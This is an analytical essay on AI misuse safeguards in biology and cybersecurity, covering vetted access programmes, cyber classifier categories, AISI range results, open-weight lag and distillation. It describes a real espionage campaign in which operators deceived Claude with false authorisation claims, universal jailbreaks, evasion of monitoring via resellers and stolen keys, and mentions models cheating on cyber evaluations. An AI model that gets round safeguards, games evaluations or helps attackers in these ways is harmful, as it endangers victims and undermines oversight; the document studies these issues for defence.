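Better classifiers can recover only part of this loss, because some legitimate work looks like an attack. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Slowing medical research can also lead to deaths, so broad blocking is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement.

Companies address this by checking who is asking. In 2025, Anthropic let some users work without its biological classifiers after staff had examined their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

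OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. It considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes the same approach for specialised biology tools. Developers would assign each tool a risk level and check users more strictly at higher levels. NTI argues that offering such tools through an API, with oversight, can widen access while keeping use responsible.

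These schemes suit established institutions best. A university with a biosafety office can supply the evidence that OpenAI wants, but a two-person start-up or a scientist in a poor country may struggle to. A rejected application can shut a researcher out of the best tools for months, while a false positive in ordinary use only weakens an answer.

Vetting is also better at keeping out amateurs than professionals. A terrorist group would have trouble posing as a pharmaceutical company, but a scientist in a state weapons programme may have a real post at a respected institute. A provider that approves a platform, like the one in the Tom's Guide report, also may not know which of the platform's users sent a request. Anthropic can reduce this risk by monitoring vetted users and keeping some safeguards on, but then it has to recognise dangerous work that looks like ordinary research, a task the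 broad filter was meant to avoid.

Many scientists may not need the strongest model. Anthropic reports that in a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A biologist with vetted access to Opus 5.5 would lose little on this task by not having Mythos 5.2. But when Fable blocks a request, it sends the request to Opus, so the safeguards on Opus have to provide almost all the protection for work like this.

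## Cyber misuse: the danger and the coverage

Biological safeguards are meant to keep an ability rare, since almost nobody can make a weapon that would start a pandemic, but many people already break into computers every day. In 2025 the FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. As Greenblatt noted, a model mainly lets people who can already do this work do it with fewer resources, so it adds to a harm that already exists.

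### Who becomes worth attacking

Leaving aside the risk of arrest, a criminal who wants money will attack a target if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small clinic takes $10,000 of skilled labour and has a 5% chance of earning $100,000. The expected takings are $5,000, so the criminals look for a richer victim. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though the criminals are no better at hacking. Many of the new victims will be small organisations that used to be safe because attacking them didn't pay, and they usually have few security staff.

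Attackers seem to be using AI in this way. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that hackers were growing more comfortable with adding AI to their existing methods, rather than trying to automate attacks from scratch. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they get AI to carry out and coordinate the steps of an attack (orchestration), rather than for their technical skill.

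Fraud, rather than hacking in the narrow sense, accounted for $17.7 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI tied $893 million to AI, about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or something similar, and its other classifiers cover only some of the remaining fraud. Even perfect cyber classifiers therefore wouldn't prevent most of today's reported losses.

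Defenders also need many of the same abilities as attackers. A company has to find the flaws in its own software before a criminal does, and the surest way to show that a flaw is serious is to exploit it. Blocking most security work therefore affects nearly every organisation that runs a computer network, whereas blocking most virology inconveniences a fairly small profession.

### What the models of 2026 can do

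The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

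Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published those results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

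| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

Each version made only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

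A 30% success rate is more dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the owner. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that these models can take over small, poorly defended networks once they are inside, but not what would happen at a bank with a good security team.

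AISI also measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. These estimates are rough because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. However, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so high scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

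An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined these two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws, since earlier models were already very good at that. This distinction affects which requests a provider most needs to block.

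### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, after the June suspension had ended, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block all such requests |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
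| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Repairing a known flaw in one's own code | Allow, though the safety margin blocks a few by mistake |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly test whether they can move data out of their own network unnoticed. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with these activities because it thinks the help would benefit attackers far more than defenders.

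Anthropic treats some searches for software flaws as low-risk and others as high-risk. It lets Fable look for flaws that other widely available models can find, since blocking that would hurt defenders without slowing attackers much. It tries to block searches for flaws that only Fable could find, and it blocks the automatic writing of exploits altogether. The full block on exploit writing fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploitation. The boundary between low-risk and high-risk work moves as other companies release better models, as do the scores on Anthropic's severity scale.

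### Why authorisation decides the middle cases

A security tester hired by a hospital and a criminal trying to extort money from it may send a model exactly the same request. The hospital has agreed to the tester's work, but that agreement was made outside the conversation, and the criminal can falsely claim to have it. A better classifier could recognise more precisely what the user is asking for, but it still couldn't verify that the hospital had agreed.

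A provider can block the request for everyone, as Fable does. It can also accept the user's claim, or vet users in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for biologists. Anthropic calls this vetting "trusted access".

Anthropic's main programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in API credits. About 200 organisations had access by the launch of Fable 5 in June, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They could then switch to Mythos 5 at less than half the price.

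Vetting shows that a user works for a genuine security company, but it doesn't show that a network's owner has agreed to a particular test. Approved organisations are also attractive targets. Anthropic has found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model before its release, but none of those attempts to get the model worked.

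### What defenders gained

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Glasswing began, and 262% above it in May.

Several Glasswing partners also described their results to the public:

- Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model didn't uncover new classes of flaws.
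- Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.
- Cloudflare reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped the company decide which ones to fix first.

Mythos Preview's results were much less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

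We can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the model. Glasswing put a lot of money and attention into finding flaws, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget. Curl is the closest thing to a test, because other AI tools had already searched its code, and the new model added little. But curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, so its result probably understates the benefit for ordinary software.

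Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantage may be fewer false alarms. The model can often write a working exploit, which proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a person doesn't have to check it. Fable's safeguards remove this ability. A defender without trusted access can use Fable to look for ordinary flaws, but needs another way to confirm which ones are real.

### What blocking costs everyone else

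When Fable 5 launched, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried it on routine tasks. He told the security magazine CSO that Fable had passed his work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's list classes incident response and log analysis as benign, so these handoffs were errors by the company's own standard. However, Lee's account gives one expert's first impressions, from before Anthropic published the list.

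How much a defender loses depends on the task. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can complete whole attacks, Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A penetration tester who has to use Opus is much worse off, while someone who wants help reading logs may hardly notice the difference. Time can matter more than the model's ability, since a hospital's only technician can't wait for Anthropic to approve an application while attackers are inside the network.

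This problem is worst for the organisations that most need help. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026) quotes Axios' account of the warning. Few small hospitals and water plants have the staff to use trusted access, so they benefit mainly when their software suppliers have it and fix the flaws for them.

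### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI was quicker to give the public a model with strong cyber abilities. Willison (2026) noted in April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, but that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Epoch AI later explained that the two models were close only when testers used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing partners received was considerably better at exploitation.

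OpenAI therefore relied on safeguards while Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users. AISI tested those safeguards before the release and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. AISI later took longer, two days, to get multi-step help from Anthropic's model, though the tests weren't identical.

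The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic offers a public model with safeguards. OpenAI has a separate cyber version of GPT-5.5 and an initiative for defenders called Daybreak, which Epoch AI counts alongside Glasswing as new spending on security.

Some sceptics pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence that a public model of that strength, with safeguards an expert can break in hours, doesn't cause a disaster within weeks. It is less informative about slower harm or the stronger models both companies have released since.

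### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

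People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review and approve it. The group used mostly standard, freely available security tools. Claude's main contribution was running them quickly against many targets at once.

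Anthropic's model training failed to stop the operation because Claude couldn't check whether the operators were authorised. They falsely claimed to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. Each task by itself looked like ordinary security work, and Claude didn't see the wider purpose. A safeguard that judges one exchange at a time would have had the same difficulty.

Monitoring eventually detected the campaign because its activity was so large and sustained. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running before anyone noticed.

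By then the group had already stolen data, and there were signs that it had passed its access to other teams, which could continue without Claude. The bans probably prevented further break-ins, but they couldn't remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. In Greenblatt's bioterrorism example, the provider succeeds if it catches the attacker any time before the weapon is finished. But a spy does damage with each successful break-in, so late detection prevents only part of the harm.

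Claude's mistakes gave the victims some protection too. It often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. We shouldn't expect this protection to last as models become more reliable.

Some researchers urged caution about the case because outsiders had done little to validate it, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Their caution is reasonable, because Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure, named no victims, and published no technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its model is powerful and its monitoring works, although admitting that Claude had helped spies was bad publicity. The basic account is credible, but the exact division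 of work between Claude and the operators is much less certain.

### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is easier to check. It includes technical traces for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described part of the method in one of them two months earlier. These are four of the report's most serious cyber cases:

| Operators | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
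| A group with suspected links to Russian intelligence | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stolen email and drone technology, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, and stolen personal data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Software providers, an airline and an energy company | Login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
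| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

According to Anthropic, the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. The Russian-linked group used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it automatically. Attackers used to have to put real work into rebuilding a tool each time defenders learned to recognise it, and AI removes much of that work.

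All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging, but Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. This also suggests that attackers could do a lot of damage without the strongest model. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, for example, had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. A company that reserves its strictest safeguards for its best model protects against the worst attacks but relies on monitoring to deal with much of the everyday harm.

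Monitoring has to be fast to prevent that harm. In one case, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation like the one in 2025 would be too late to help that victim, though it can help later ones.

People who use someone else's account are also harder to monitor. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and hid the traffic among the owners' requests. Closing such an account cuts off the customer as well as the attacker. Attackers can also buy stolen access or run open-weight models, so a company's reports cover only part of the problem.

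Government warnings cover attacks that use any AI model. On December 5, 2026, the FBI announced that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no victims and announced no arrests. A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

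The FBI's main example is ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to test security. It came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8, but 90% of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels seen online through late November first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to legitimate researchers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

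Because such tools work so fast, the FBI wants organisations to automate their first response, for example by cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected computers before a person reviews the case. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this advice and the bureau's list of 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks. The warning is good evidence that AI-enabled attacks are now common enough to worry the authorities, but it includes no count of incidents or estimate of damage, so we can't use it to measure how much AI has added to either.

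### Which attacks could be catastrophic

Most of these attacks are damaging but not catastrophic. The difference depends partly on whether the harm arrives all at once. Suppose 300 hospitals each lose their computers for a day. If this happens on different days, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital. If it happens to all of them on the same day, there may be nowhere to take patients, and many more people could die even though the total number of lost days is the same.

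An attacker might cause this kind of harm through software that many organisations share. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, and another case involved thousands of customers. The affiliates used the stolen data to demand payment, but someone who wanted to cause destruction might have been able to use similar access to shut down many of those customers at once.

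Attacks on the machinery that runs power stations, water plants and factories could do physical damage, which takes longer to repair. In August 2026, several US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to target one brand of industrial controller with AI-written scripts. The agencies called this "an active threat", according to PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'*, but they described only reconnaissance and tool development. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that a month earlier someone had attacked 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. That attack shows that some people are willing to target water supplies, whether or not AI helped them.

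Criminals usually have little reason to cause a catastrophe, because they want victims who can pay. Governments may have a reason, especially in wartime. The FBI's cyber strategy says that state-sponsored groups already gain access to critical infrastructure so that they can disrupt it later. The threat of retaliation may stop them from using that access. These groups also depend least on a company's API, because they have skilled staff and can run their own models. But the 2025 espionage campaign shows that a state-sponsored group may still choose a hosted model when it is the most convenient tool.

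The damage would also depend on how quickly people could restore services. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that an attack on several sectors would disrupt the communications that officials need to organise a response. It recommends preparing an operations centre where agencies and the military can work together in person.

None of the attacks described here caused mass deaths or a lasting collapse of infrastructure. The evidence for catastrophic risk consists of attackers' preparations, the rapid progress in AISI's tests, and the three successful runs on Cooling Tower, a simulation without defenders. This evidence makes a catastrophic attack plausible but gives us no good way to estimate how likely one is.

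Greenblatt's argument that providers can tolerate more misses in cybercrime than in bioterrorism holds for theft and extortion. But an attacker who plans to sabotage a water plant starts in much the same way as one who plans to steal its billing records, by looking for a way in, collecting passwords and exploring the network. A provider that sees only these early steps can't tell which attack it is helping with, so it can't safely tolerate as many misses as it could for theft alone.

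## Ways to get a capable model without the safeguards

Stein-Perlman's argument implies that a safeguard matters only where it blocks help that an attacker can't get from another model. The amount of such help depends on which other models the attacker can use. Besides stealing weights, an attacker can download an open-weight model, go to a company with weaker safeguards, buy access from a reseller, or use a model that another developer trained on the safeguarded model's answers.

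### Open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in cyberattacks. AISI took an open model's score, found the closed model that had scored about the same, and counted the months between the two releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technical person with little security training and the hardest requiring more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

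| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured six to ten months. The new range describes only the best open model. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks even then. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

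Open models were cheaper too. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals with very little effort.

A shorter lag doesn't have to mean that open models are closer in ability, because closed models have been improving faster. AISI's earlier estimates of how quickly leading models move on to longer cyber tasks allow a rough conversion:

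ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With the 2025 lag of six to ten months and a doubling time of eight months, leading closed models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. With a lag of four to seven months and the later doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8. Both doubling times are uncertain, but on these figures the lag has shortened and the gap in ability has not narrowed.

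### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
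| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model gained the power to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The lag depends heavily on which result we use. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But neither open model produced a single full exploit on ExploitBench, so the lag for that ability hadn't ended and its length was still unknown. Fable 5's safeguards try to block this ability completely, so in July they were still denying attackers an ability not yet available in open models.

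Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models made it pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's strongest model. The argument is strong for some tasks. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites tests by two companies in which GLM-5.2 did well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. The ExploitBench results, published a month after Uren's article, show that the argument was premature for exploiting flaws.

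TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. A criminal whom Fable refuses can therefore use Kimi K3 instead, which can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone has given it initial access.

### No measured lag in biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for biology. The comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. The nearest figure is a general estimate from December 2025, in which AISI used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

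If that gap also held for biology, then by spring 2026 free models would have matched the hosted models that Hong and colleagues gave to novices in summer 2025. Any uplift those novices got would then be available without safeguards. This is a guess, because a model can do well on general tests without being much use in a laboratory.

Specialised biological models, which analyse or design proteins and genomes, are often open from the start. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that developers typically publish the weights and that the models are small enough to train and modify easily. There may therefore be no lag before such tools are available without safeguards.

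### Companies with weaker safeguards

An attacker who doesn't want to run a model can look for a more permissive provider. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, scores models on performance and security. Its *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that in July the latest leading models were fairly close in performance, averaging between about 38% and 53%, but their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16 for xAI's Grok 4.3, with GLM-5.2 at 47. A single score can't show how each model handles questions about weapons, but a difference this large suggests that attackers have a real choice.

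AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they tested the model while Moonshot still hosted it. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

Suppose that three companies offer equally capable models, and that a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to get past the first company's safeguards, 30 hours for the second's and two hours for the third's (the numbers are invented). An attacker who knows this will choose the third model. Raising the third company's figure to 20 hours would make the attack take ten times as long, while doubling the first company's figure to 80 hours would not slow this attacker at all. This is another reason to think that an engineer could do more good on a team whose safeguards are weak than on one whose safeguards are already strong.

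A permissive host is still a smaller problem than an open model of the same ability, because the host can close accounts and its government can order it to improve its safeguards or shut down.

### Resold access

Attackers can also use a well-guarded model through someone else's account. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns programs such as ARTEX, which let a model run much of an attack by itself. The agency explained that these programs are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

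According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The programs search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them. So attackers are doing real damage without needing the best model. Martin's article gives no count of attacks and doesn't separate open models from resold access, so we can't tell which route contributes more.

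A reseller's customers escape only some of a provider's safeguards. Their requests still go to the provider's computers, where the classifiers check them as usual. But identity checks, bans and reports to the police stop working, because they apply to the reseller's accounts and not to the person making the request.

Greenblatt's arithmetic applies only if one catch is enough to stop an attacker. Suppose monitors catch 5% of harmful queries, but a reseller has spread an attacker's 100 queries over 50 accounts. The provider catches about five queries and closes about five accounts, but the attacker finishes the project through the other 45. To do better, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for example from the content of the requests or how the owner pays for the accounts.

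Resale therefore weakens monitoring much more than it weakens blocking. That makes it a bigger concern for models such as Opus 4.6, where Anthropic relied on monitoring for cyber misuse, than for Fable, where a classifier blocks such requests no matter who sends them.

### Distillation

A distilled model, which is trained on a hosted model's answers, has none of the hosted model's classifiers or account checks. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it.

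A distilled copy can learn only from answers the original model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. If hosted models refuse to write exploits, a developer who collects their answers gets no examples of exploits, so misuse safeguards on the original would also limit the copy.

This result could have other explanations. Mythos Preview, which was especially strong at exploitation, was available only to selected partners, so outsiders couldn't have collected its answers with or without classifiers. Writing a full exploit may also be hard for a model at Kimi K3's general level of capability.

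Providers try to detect distillation, but it is harder to recognise than a request for a weapon because every question can be harmless. The evidence is in the volume and pattern of the questions. A developer who wants three million answers within 30 days could spread the questions over 2,000 accounts, so that each account sends 50 a day, about as many as a busy programmer might. Resellers make detection even harder because their accounts mix questions from many customers.

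A provider can also reveal less in each answer, which is why Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' reasoning. There is little public evidence about how much distillation any of these measures prevents. Preventing distillation would be valuable, though, if Orr is right that open-weight developers keep up largely by distilling. If it lengthened their lag from four months to seven, every misuse safeguard on the hosted model would be useful for 75% longer, even without improvements.

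### What a temporary lead is worth

As an example of the lag, suppose Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with perfect cyber safeguards. (In reality it had none that blocked requests.) Going by the release dates in AISI's comparison, attackers would have had no free model that did as well on AISI's short tasks until June, when they could have downloaded GLM-5.2. For long attacks, the safeguards would have lasted until July, when Kimi K3 reached a similar average on The Last Ones.

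After that, the safeguards on Opus 4.6 would have stopped hardly anyone while still blocking some legitimate work, so Anthropic would have had a good reason to relax them. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5 by letting it search for flaws that other widely available models can find.

Delaying criminals' access to an unguarded model by four or five months can prevent a lot of ordinary crime. If the model would let them break into 20 more companies a month, a four-month delay prevents 80 break-ins and a seven-month delay prevents 140. Criminals don't carry out the prevented break-ins later, because they would have been attacking companies then anyway.

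The delay does less to stop someone who is planning a single catastrophe and can wait. This person starts in June instead of February, and the four months save lives only if the person gives up, gets caught or faces defences that society built in the meantime.

A provider that keeps releasing better models with good safeguards always protects the newest few months of progress, but it protects any particular ability only briefly, until open models catch up. If an ability is too dangerous for anyone to have without oversight, a provider's safeguards can only postpone the problem unless someone also prevents or safeguards the release of open models with that ability.

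KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. If a downloadable model matches them four to seven months after the announcement, attackers could have the same ability between April and July 2027.

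That forecast could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps closed models made in spring 2026, and the same caution applies to this forecast. Developers may also decide not to publish the weights of such a model, or governments may stop them.

### Filtering dangerous data out of training

Developers who publish weights need a safeguard that lasts when others modify the model. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data before pretraining so that the model never learns it. Greenblatt proposed this for a hosted model, but it is more important for an open one because most of the alternatives are so easy to remove. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can be enough to undo refusal training.

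Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering through fine-tuning for less than $100 at current prices, on the study's model of 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers).

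Their own study, published by AISI in October 2026, tested filtering the training data of protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the data. They then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict what a mutation does and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

Models trained without viral data did worse on viral proteins than models trained with it, and about as well on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins also widened with model size. When predicting the effects of mutations in these proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from being larger as the unfiltered ones did, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On other proteins they gained 99% as much. But much of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for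 some other families.

Fine-tuning on the missing data brought back nearly all of the lost ability, at a cost of less than $80 even for the largest model. That model had nearly five times as many parameters as the next largest and needed three to six times as much computing to restore. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000, which still wouldn't stop a small group with a serious plan.

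These results come from one family of models, with each version trained only once, and the tests measure ability with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. The price also excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public.

The main obstacle may therefore be skill, since many people who could pay $80 have never trained a model. Hosted models can supply some of that skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping people remove safeguards from open biological models as one of the risks from language models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. So a provider that wants to prevent biological misuse has to consider requests for programming help as well as questions about biology.

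### Rebuilding a restricted tool

NTI proposes managed access, in which the developer of a biological tool keeps the code and weights private and lets only approved users in. This fails if an outsider can rebuild the tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents can do this.

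Each agent got the training data and either a paper describing the tool or only the paper's abstract. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers scored the agent's version against the original on a single measure. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 attempted it.

| Tool | Result | Average cost per attempt |
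|---|---|---|
| A private tool for designing molecules | All four models roughly matched it | $12.73 |
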